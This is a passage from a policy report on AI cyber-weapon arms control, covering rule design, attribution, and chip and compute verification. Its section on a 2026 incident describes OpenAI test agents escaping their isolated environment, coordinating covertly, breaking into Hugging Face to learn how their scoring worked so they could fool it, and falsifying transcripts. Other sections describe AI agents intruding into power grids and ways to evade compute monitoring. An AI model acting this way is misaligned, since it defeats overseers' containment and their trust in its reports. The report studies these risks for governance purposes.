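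| Global Call, 2025 (cyber example) | Transfer, through uncontrolled release | AI developers, through their governments | International agreement, form left open |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025 | Capability, through limits on training | States in the coalition and their developers | Treaty |
| Interface, 2025 | Targets; effects; loss of control | States that run cyber operations | Norm |
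| Jiang, 2026 | Targets; autonomy | The United States and China | Bilateral red lines, form left open |

### An agent in a foreign power grid

Suppose an army's AI agent finds a flaw in a foreign power company's network, gets in and leaves itself a way back. It doesn't damage anything or interrupt the power supply. In early 2024, the cyber agencies of five countries warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were doing much the same in American infrastructure, to be ready for a crisis. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) also lists malware planted in Russia's power grid.

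Neither a ban on harmful effects nor the UN norm on critical infrastructure would cover this operation, because it has had no harmful effects. The army would break these rules only if it caused an outage, and by then the victim could no longer prevent it.

A rule on protected targets might cover the army's intrusion, depending on the verb. If the rule forbids states to "attack" power grids, the army can argue that entering a network is not an attack. If it forbids them to enter the networks that run power grids, the army broke the rule when it entered. Smith's pledge not to "target" infrastructure falls somewhere between the two. His proposed duty to report vulnerabilities is much clearer, and the army violates it by not reporting the flaw.

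Under the duties that Pawlak and Géry emphasise, the army has broken none of the security standards, since those apply to each state's own infrastructure, but the victim may well have broken them by leaving the flaw unrepaired. Stronger defences might have kept the agent out, but no one could accuse the army of a violation unless the treaty also included its optional ban.

Under a rule on autonomy, whether an operation complies depends on who approved the entry. An AI agent's break-in at a power company would comply if an officer had chosen the target and authorised the entry. It would break the rule if the agent had been told to gather intelligence on a ministry and had entered the company's network without approval because the two shared a supplier. An outside observer would see the same traces in both cases.

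A capability rule limits which models a state may acquire, so it doesn't specifically prohibit attacks on power grids. Suppose an army uses an AI agent to gain access to a grid. If the agent's model exceeds the permitted level, the state broke the rule when it acquired the model, and would have broken it even if the army had used the model only to protect its own networks. If the model is below that level, the state may use it against the grid without breaking the rule. A ban on transfer doesn't apply either, unless the army gives the agent or the access to someone else, such as a militia or a criminal group.

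Sven Herpig's paper for Interface deals with this case most directly. He drew on 34 interviews with practitioners and researchers to write seven "red flags", signs that a state's cyber operation has become irresponsible and that the victim should respond firmly. One of them is keeping access to civilian infrastructure in order to disrupt it later. Since a defender often cannot tell whether disruption is the goal, Herpig looks for clues in the code, such as tools made for industrial machinery or a design that makes it easy to add a function for wiping data. He calls operations against power grids "inherently irresponsible", so the army's operation raises a red flag even without such clues.

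AI agents make it harder to tell what an intrusion is for. Code built for industrial machinery reveals its purpose, but a general agent can spend months in a network with nothing more suspicious than a stolen password, then write that code at the last moment. This strengthens the case for forbidding entry to certain networks outright.

Such a rule would also forbid espionage inside those networks. Spies would lose less from a ban covering power grids than from one covering foreign ministries, because a grid's control systems contain few political secrets, but military planners would still give up something they value. Risky Business' *When do cyber campaigns cross a line* doubts that Herpig's list will change anyone's behaviour, because the people who plan cyber operations don't care about norms. But it accepts that governments care about political consequences and retaliation. A clear list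 of forbidden networks would help a victim justify both.

### What counts as an AI cyber weapon?

Any agreement that singles out AI has to separate it from ordinary automation. The NotPetya malware of 2017 used no AI model, yet it spread from machine to machine by itself and cost Merck, Maersk and FedEx about $300 million each. An attack can also use AI without being automated, as when a model finds a flaw and writes an exploit that a soldier then runs by hand. Investigators who later examine the victim's computers may find no evidence that AI was involved.

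An agreement could define AI by the model, for instance with a compute threshold. That would give negotiators a number, but the threshold would cover models that most people use for office work. It would also go out of date as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power, a concern participants raised at The Future Society's meeting.

Another option is to define AI by function, so that the rule covers any software that selects targets or moves into new systems without a person's approval. Nobody would have to decide whether a program counts as AI. The rule would also cover self-spreading malware like NotPetya, which seems an advantage given the damage such programs have done.

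The difficulty then is defining "approval". In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic described, a person authorised the break-in after reviewing the agent's findings for a few minutes. Governments would disagree about whether so brief a review counts as human control. Participants at The Future Society's meeting expected human control to be very hard to verify.

The word "weapon" is no easier to define, because advanced AI is dual use, as *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stresses. AI companies already face a similar problem when they decide which requests a model should refuse. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* finds that lists of "offensive" capabilities lead to inconsistent decisions and hinder defenders, while attackers can evade them by splitting up the work, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did. A treaty that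 relied on such a list would have the same faults and be harder to amend than a company's rules.

The American defence policy think tank NIPP (2026) concludes that arms control is the wrong model altogether. It argues that governments are wrong to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. This is a serious objection to limits on capability, but a much weaker one to rules on targets and effects, which regulate conduct, as Sheptukhina recommends.

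The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem, because industry uses many toxic chemicals. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Negotiators could likewise define a cyber weapon as an AI agent that a state prepares for use against forbidden targets. But this definition would be harder to verify. Chemical inspectors can check quantities, and a tonne of sarin at a pesticide factory would reveal a violation. Counting copies of a model would not reveal its purpose, because the same copy can defend one network and attack another.

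### Defence, espionage and the case for a rule on AI

Most proposals would allow ordinary defence, but Taddeo and Floridi also use "defence" for "active" measures, such as breaking into an attacker's computer to delete data. An agreement that exempted everything a government called defence would permit the automatic retaliation that Taddeo, Floridi and Jiang all fear. A narrower exemption would cover only what defenders do on their own networks, or on other people's with the owner's consent.

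Espionage would almost certainly get some exemption. The international legal experts who worked on the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to how the law applies to cyber operations, agreed that customary international law does not forbid spying as such. Herpig also treats political espionage as something states tolerate. But if the exemption applied everywhere, an army that had broken into a power grid's network could say it was only collecting information, so the exemption would have to exclude the listed networks. The Future Society's participants also expected governments to invoke national security when red lines became inconvenient, and a treaty that let each state decide when to do so would restrain very little.

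A harder objection is that a good rule on effects would make a rule on AI unnecessary. Cutting a hospital's power endangers patients equally whether an AI agent or a person does it. Pawlak and Géry mention AI only in passing, and this doesn't weaken their treaty.

Supporters of AI rules such as Taddeo, Floridi and Jiang would point to speed. A rule on effects applies only after the harm has happened, and two automated systems could turn a misunderstanding into a serious exchange of attacks before either government knew that anyone had broken a rule. Requiring human approval would slow these systems down. It would also slow down defence, so it makes more sense for actions inside another country's networks than for blocking an intruder at home.

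An agreement could also address unintended damage, which the UN norm does not cover. It could require a named person to approve each entry into a sensitive network, so that someone can be held responsible. But negotiators could cover such damage without mentioning AI by dropping the norm's intent requirement. Herpig's red flag on physical harm already applies regardless of what the operator intended.

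The argument about transfer is stronger. A ban on harmful effects restrains governments that fear being caught, but does little to stop a criminal who has obtained a capable agent. Limits on who may release such agents could make it less likely that criminals obtain them, and rules on military conduct cannot replace those limits. AI-specific rules therefore seem most useful for controlling release and requiring human approval of actions in foreign networks, while a ban on deliberately damaging a power grid need not mention AI.

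## Could anyone tell whether a state had broken the agreement?

Even a well-drafted ban on damaging power grids would restrain few governments that thought they could break it unnoticed. Arms control treaties address this through verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are complying. Verification has a good record with missiles and nuclear material. Code is much harder to inspect, so a cyber agreement would depend mostly on attribution, or identifying who was responsible after an attack.

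### How inspectors check nuclear promises

Most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and each has to declare how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep watch with surveillance equipment. If some of the material is missing, the state has to explain where it went.

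The inspectors also need to know that the declaration is complete, because a state could declare some sites accurately and hide others. To find undeclared sites, the IAEA analyses its own information, takes tips from national intelligence agencies, and investigates places that look suspicious. Its original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments made the system much stronger after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

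The United States and the Soviet Union checked some of their treaties with satellites and, presumably, spies. For others, they exchanged lists of their weapons and visited each other's bases to confirm the lists. Nuclear test bans rely on a network of 300 stations that detect the shock waves and particles from an explosion. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each system. That record can't include undiscovered violations, but these systems did catch the few serious attempts at cheating that have come to light.

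*Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) reduces the checks in such treaties to four: inspectors locate things, count them, measure them against a threshold, or trace their sale. All four are much easier when the things are physical objects.

### Why the same steps fail for code

If a state declares that it has 40 attack tools, the number means very little, because anyone can copy a file in seconds and keep the copy in another country. An inspector who finds undeclared attack software on a server still hasn't proved a violation, because security teams use the same software to test their own networks.

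Checking for completeness is harder still. Reinhold and Reuter point out that encryption can make a store of files look like empty disk space, and only someone with the right software and password can open it. Roguski (2021) argues in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* that inspectors would need access to a government's entire network, and that no state would accept this.

Roguski, a Polish international lawyer, thinks the main problem with verification is that inspecting a cyber weapon could make it ineffective. Inspectors would have to read the exploit's code, and their government could then fix the flaw and update its security software to recognise the rest of the attack. Even states with a policy of reporting vulnerabilities pass on only about 90 percent of those they find, and presumably keep the others for their own use. A White House official once called demands for immediate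 disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

AI agents could also make a declared stockpile less informative. An army with a capable agent might keep few exploits and have the agent write new ones when ordered to attack. It could honestly declare a nearly empty arsenal, but the declaration would not reassure other states.

Reinhold and Reuter suggest tracking a facility's power supply, cooling, network capacity and number of maintenance staff, which are visible from outside and hard to disguise. In 2013, the security firm Mandiant used such signs to support its conclusion that a Chinese army hacking unit was working in a particular area. But these signs show a facility's size, not its purpose. They will also miss small operations, which AISI's tests suggest can now do a lot.

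Monitors could learn more from logs of the traffic entering and leaving a network. They could look for attacks that use known flaws, or for connections to services that hide a user's location. They couldn't recognise an attack through an unknown flaw as it happened, but they could search tamper-proof logs for it once the flaw became public. Few armed forces would let a rival keep such records, and a state could evade the monitors by launching its attacks from somebody else's network.

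### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation of why governments seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement will work.

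Their model implies that distrust alone can't explain why arms control is rare. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state would lose nothing by accepting so much monitoring that cheating was no longer worth the risk.

Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces.

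The conflict between verification and secrecy is about as severe as it can be for exploits, because inspectors need the same information that makes the weapon work. At a military base, careful rules can limit what else inspectors learn. States might do better to inspect something less secret than exploits, such as the chips that run AI models.

States could also agree only to rules that each side can check by its own means, as the naval powers did. Coe and Vaynman expect this to be harder for cyber weapons than for warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian ships. But their comparison is about possessing weapons, and if a rule limits their use instead, the victim has some of the evidence.

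*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) draws on interviews with experts about the obstacles. The experts saw no chance of verifying limits on cyber tools, according to ESMT Berlin's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves*. This supports Sheptukhina's case for regulating conduct instead. Enforcing rules on conduct requires establishing who acted.

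### Working out who did it

Attributing a cyberattack to a state involves technical evidence, intelligence and a political decision. Investigators compare the attack's code, servers and timing with those of earlier attacks. Intelligence agencies may know from an informant or an intercepted message who gave the order. Ministers then decide whether to accuse anyone. An accusation could expose the informant and oblige the ministers to respond to the attack.

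The destructive NotPetya malware of 2017 shows how technical evidence can help identify an attacker. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the evidence. The attackers had reused disk-wiping code and a password-stealing routine from the same group's earlier operations, and their servers overlapped with those used in a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Any one of these clues could mislead, because attackers can copy code and borrow servers, but they are much less likely to all point to the wrong group.

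Even so, no public record shows who authorised malware that could spread so far beyond Ukraine. Malik and colleagues distinguish between identifying the state whose system acted, the unit that deployed it and the commander behind it. If the unit belongs to the armed forces, identifying it is usually enough to hold the state responsible. This is much harder when a government works through a militia or a criminal gang, because the accuser has to show that the state had effective control of the operation. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping a group, and even choosing its targets, was not enough.

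Attribution can also be slow. The charges over NotPetya came three years after the attack, although Britain and the United States had publicly blamed Russia in February 2018.

AI agents could make attribution harder by removing clues that come from people's habits, such as favourite tools, working hours and the language of comments in the code. If two armies used the same model, their operations might look alike. There is little public evidence on this yet.

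An agent that runs on a company's servers leaves records there, as the 2025 espionage campaign did at Anthropic, but those records are hard to connect to a particular attack. The victim doesn't know which company's model the agent uses, and the company can't see what the agent does to anyone's network. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect the two. An authorised investigator, such as a police agency, places distinctive text where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the company searches its logs from a narrow period to find the account that sent it.

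An attacker could filter out an odd string of characters, so Chocron and colleagues also use signals that the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and layout of a web page. Removing these would spoil the attack. In their tests, the method was reliable even against attackers who tried to evade it. But it doesn't cover a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, as a military model probably would. It also identifies only an account, so someone would still have to connect the account holder to a government.

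### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, in a system meant to be closed off from the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring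 worked, so they could fool it.

A victim can learn a lot about a cyberattack without learning who carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in that lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, but it still did not know which model was behind it.

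The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alarm on OpenAI's research systems led it to investigate on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

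Making the connection took a week from the end of the break-in, even though both companies wanted the answer and shared what they knew. A state that had ordered the attack would have had no reason to help. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to make legal decisions before it knows whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a laboratory. In a military crisis, a government might have to decide whether to retaliate before it knows who attacked.

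OpenAI calls its agents' actions unintended. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that describing the agents as acting on their own shifts some of the blame away from the company, even though people decided to switch off the safeguards. OpenAI also had warnings. By its own account, in late June its staff traced suspicious activity, including agents' use of a message board, to an earlier run of the same test and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

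American law does not clearly settle who is liable. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, argues that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the main US computer crime law requires intent, which no person at OpenAI had, and suggests that negligence may fit better. Hugging Face has said it won't sue.

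If the agents had escaped from an army's laboratory and broken into a foreign ministry, the army's government would be responsible for their conduct, though it might not have broken a rule that forbids only intentional damage. Blaming a commander personally would be harder because, as Malik and colleagues note, an agent working at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. If the agents had escaped from a private company instead, the company's location alone would not make its government responsible, but the ministry might see the same traces in both cases.

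A government that had ordered an attack could claim that its AI agents had escaped from a test. This excuse would be less useful if an attack broke the agreement whether or not the state intended it. An agreement could also require the owner of an escaped agent to stop it, tell the victim, preserve the logs and let in outside investigators.

OpenAI did much of this voluntarily. It let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days and gave them more than a thousand transcripts, but it limited what they investigated and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, apparently to fool the automatic scoring rather than people. An army would probably allow investigators far less access, and even full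 access to an agent's logs might not reveal everything it had done.

### How likely does detection have to be?

How good attribution would need to be depends on how much a state could gain or lose by cheating. Suppose it gains G if it cheats and isn't caught, loses L if it is caught, and has a probability p of being caught. Cheating then brings an average return of (1 − p)G − pL. The state does better by complying when that return is negative, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + L).

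If a state gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 3 if caught, a chance of detection above 25 percent should deter it. If the gain is 9 and the loss is 1, the chance has to be above 90 percent. These invented numbers show that weak attribution may be enough to protect targets of little military value if the penalties are serious, but that it will not protect a target that could decide a war.

Accusers also make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspicious incidents are real violations. If investigators recognise 90 percent of the violations but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the innocent incidents, they will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

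| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Innocent incidents | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All incidents | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or about 32 percent. Catching every violation would raise that share to just 34 percent, because innocent incidents are much more common than violations. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to about 83 percent. An accuser therefore gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few violations.

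False alarms also weaken the reason to comply, since a state that might be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. If a state that complied still had a 10 percent chance of being punished, the 25 percent threshold in the first example would rise to 32.5 percent. Coe and Vaynman's model is more elaborate, but it accounts only for missed cheating, not false alarms.

The calculation covers a single decision, but a state that cheats repeatedly has more chances of getting caught. If each operation had an independent 25 percent chance of detection, a state would have only about a 6 percent chance of completing ten undetected. An alarm is also just the start of an investigation, and further evidence can raise the probability that an accusation is correct well above 32 percent. But attackers can plant evidence against someone else, so mistakes are not random.

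Timing also matters, because identifying the attacker a month later doesn't undo a blackout during an invasion. The loss L depends on whether the victim and its allies are willing to punish the attacker, which the attacker has to guess. The calculation also assumes that someone chose to cheat. Penalties can't deter a violation that an AI agent commits without anyone choosing it, though they might lead governments to test their agents more carefully.

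### Who should make the accusation?

A state accused by its rival can dismiss the evidence as propaganda. Findings from an international body, like the ones proposed by Brad Smith and by Taddeo and Floridi, might be harder to dismiss. Roguski suggests international mechanisms for review, reporting and follow-up, but concedes that they would be hard to set up in the current climate.

An impartial body could reduce false alarms by requiring several independent kinds of evidence before it blamed anyone. It would also give smaller countries an alternative to American or Chinese intelligence.

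The best evidence of a violation is often secret, and publishing it may show the accused state how it was caught, making the next violation harder to detect. States could instead share the evidence privately with an international body, as intelligence agencies already do when they give the IAEA tips about suspected nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors can often visit a site to check a tip, but a cyber body would need the accused state's permission to examine a military unit's computers. Without that permission, it might have to trust the agency that sent the tip.

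The body would also be slow. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed a week even with full cooperation, and an international panel would probably take months, which is too late to calm a crisis. Governments would argue over who sat on the panel, as they did over who would lead the UN Global Mechanism's two smaller groups.

Malik and colleagues propose a domestic check that needs no treaty. A government that authorised an autonomous agent for an attack that could affect civilian infrastructure would have to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours. The committee could question the officials who reviewed the decision and then publish a censored summary. This avoids the attribution problem, because a government knows what it has authorised. But at most one of the six democratic oversight bodies that Malik and colleagues examined could lawfully receive such a notice today, and China has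 no comparable institution.

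## Could monitoring chips and models make an agreement checkable?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building to house them and months of heavy electricity use, whereas an exploit can fit in an email. Several research groups have therefore proposed that inspectors monitor the chips behind AI agents instead of the exploits the agents write. Inspectors might well catch a state that trained a forbidden model this way, but they would probably miss one that used a permitted model to attack a power grid.

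### Why chips are easier to monitor than code

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. A government that could track the chips from the factory to the data centre would know most of the places where anyone could train a frontier model. Belfield proposes that countries be allowed to import advanced chips only if they accept international safeguards.

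Counting chips also reveals less than reading an exploit. The inspector learns how much computing power a site has, and the chips work just as well afterwards. States have accepted more intrusive inspections than this, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other visit their nuclear weapon bases. Information about what the chips are doing is far more sensitive, because it involves the model, its training data and its developer's methods.

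Belfield assumes that progress in AI will keep requiring more computing power. He concedes that better algorithms, or training across scattered sites, would weaken his case. Inspectors would also have to look well beyond the most famous developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

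### Six ways to check

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Organisations that own or use so many chips would confidentially declare them and say what they did with them. Inspectors would then check that

- the chips really did the declared work,
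- that work followed the rules,
- the declared data centres did no other large job, and
- nobody had left a large data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, out of the declaration.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation it is most likely to get away with. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation, but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The state will build the hidden data centre, and improving the other three checks won't help.

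Baker and colleagues therefore propose six methods, or "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four checks. The first relies on features inside the chips, the next two on devices attached to them, and the last three on people.

| Method | What it observes | Who could defeat it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has run | A chip maker that plants a back door, or an owner who tampers with the chip | Early versions do, but they are probably hackable |
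| Network taps | Data passing between chips | An operator who disguises one job as another or tampers with the tap | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with the declared work | An operator who fakes records or keeps the violation within the margin of error | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | A small, loyal team | Could start now |
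| Interviews | Employees' answers | Employees who lie convincingly | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | A state that keeps secrets well | Yes |

The chip features would give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a log and sign it with a digital key that the chip's owner cannot read. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties feed secret data into a program they have both examined and get back only the result. An inspector could use it to test a secret model for hacking skill and learn only whether it passed. AISI has piloted confidential safety tests of this sort with Anthropic.

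Both features require trust in whoever made the chip. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect back doors in the other's chips. States might also have to replace many older chips that they could not make secure.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this problem because both sides could examine the devices before attaching them to existing chips. With sensors, inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on a small computer cluster that both sides had secured, then check whether all the declared work accounted for the power the site had used. An operator could still cheat by claiming that a job ran less efficiently than it did and using the spare capacity for something else. Inspectors would therefore need good estimates of how efficiently each job could have run.

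The three methods that rely on people need no new technology and can work very well. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites three whistleblowers who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. An officer in a secret military unit would face a much harsher choice. The three methods may also fail together, since a small team with no whistleblowers is likely to lie well in interviews too.

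### From nuclear history to tests on real chips

In a 2023 study, Baker was cautiously hopeful because strong nuclear inspection systems had grown out of weak ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear sites, and the two superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker recommended starting with a limited system for AI that states could expand quickly after a scare, and meanwhile developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. He judged that with this preparation the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. But he considered only the training of large models on specialised chips, and his cost estimates assumed that no one could evade the rules by using ordinary chips.

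A year later, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by the cooperation each requires. A state can use five without the suspected state's permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, and the tracking of electricity use, customs records and payments. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's consent. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden work, need the manufacturers' help.

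They also describe how a state could evade the first group. It could build a data centre underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, put the data centre inside a power station, buy chips through shell companies, or use older chips. These methods become easier as the banned computing task gets smaller.

Much of the technology was still missing in April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that proposals for international agreements relied on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run had followed the rules.

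Later papers are more concrete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could use its records as evidence of what the whole site had done, without tapping every chip. They would still need a separate way to decide whether that work was allowed.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) sets out a statistical test based on a site's electricity use. The test assumes the site is doing its declared work, then looks for signs that a training run has replaced some inference (running a finished model). The power figures in the analysis are for a single accelerator board, but the paper argues that the method should work at other scales because detection depends on the size of the signal relative to the meter's noise.

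*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) goes further by using measurements from a real chip, an Nvidia H200. The recordings include bursts of training hidden inside work declared as inference. This is progress since 2024, but measuring one chip in a laboratory is much easier than measuring 100,000 in a building whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to further research, so the loophole that worried Baker is still open.

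Inspectors could use these tools to check three claims: that a state has not trained a forbidden model, has not trained a model for attack, and is not using its models to attack anyone.

### Has the state trained a forbidden model?

The simplest rule is a compute threshold for training runs. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold for closer scrutiny. Wasil and colleagues estimated that the most powerful models of the time had used about 10²⁵, or about a tenth of that.

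Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of those models had set new performance records. Liberty Times (2026), in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, points out that California's AI safety law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, so it may miss some very capable ones.

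On the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3×10²⁶ operations, and that a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. These are an outsider's estimates, but he is right to focus on the strongest models, because a threshold only has to catch the dangerous ones.

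Even a well-placed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations to train today will take C/6ᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations. It also shows how many chips would be needed to finish the training in 90 days, if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice.

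| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | about 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | about 890 |
| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | about 150 |

After two years, the job no longer needs thousands of chips, so the plan by Baker and colleagues does not cover it. After three years, it might need only a small part of an ordinary data centre. Faster chips would bring both dates forward.

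The decline may be slower for someone training in secret, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A slower decline would delay the problem but not remove it.

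Governments could lower the threshold. Liberty Times reports that Anthropic proposed in June to cut it to a tenth of its current level. At sixfold improvement a year, that would offset only about 15 months of progress. It would also cover smaller developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that a threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. An international agreement that kept lowering its threshold would face the same objection each time and would need more inspectors.

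A lower threshold also requires more accurate monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log how they use their chips and let independent auditors check the logs. They concede that their basic method is not robust enough against a company that wants to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If a company had 100,000 chips like those in the table, 6 percent of them could do about 1.9×10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is too little to break a limit of 10²⁶, but nearly twice a limit of 10²⁵.

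Another option is to measure the model instead of the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies that pretraining loss omits the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks such as writing code.

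According to Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A model could presumably become much better at hacking in the second stage of training while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with other evidence and give independent evaluators access to the companies' internal processes.

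States could also try to slow the improvement. Baker and colleagues mention limits on making chips and on expensive experiments with new algorithms. The second limit would require inspecting research as well as training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to do that and warns that its findings could also help people evade the restrictions.

### Has the state trained a model for attack?

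A rule could permit large models but forbid training them for military purposes. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might check compliance by looking for weapons data in the training material. This could work for a model that designs missiles, but it works badly for hacking, because both the skill and the training material also have civilian uses. The two OpenAI models that beat AISI's hardest cyber range are general commercial products, and a ban on training with military data would probably have allowed both.

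An army could also train an ordinary model under inspection and later give it a little extra training in breaking into power grids. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because the remainder may take too little computing power to notice.

Inspectors would do better to test what the finished model can do. Baker gives the example of a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber skills reach a set level on an objective test. Inspectors could apply this rule without working out why the model had those skills, and with confidential computing they wouldn't need a copy of the model. But the rule would also stop people from building equally skilled models for defence. An army could also add the skills after its model passed the test, so inspectors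 would have to repeat the test.

### Is the state attacking anyone with its models?

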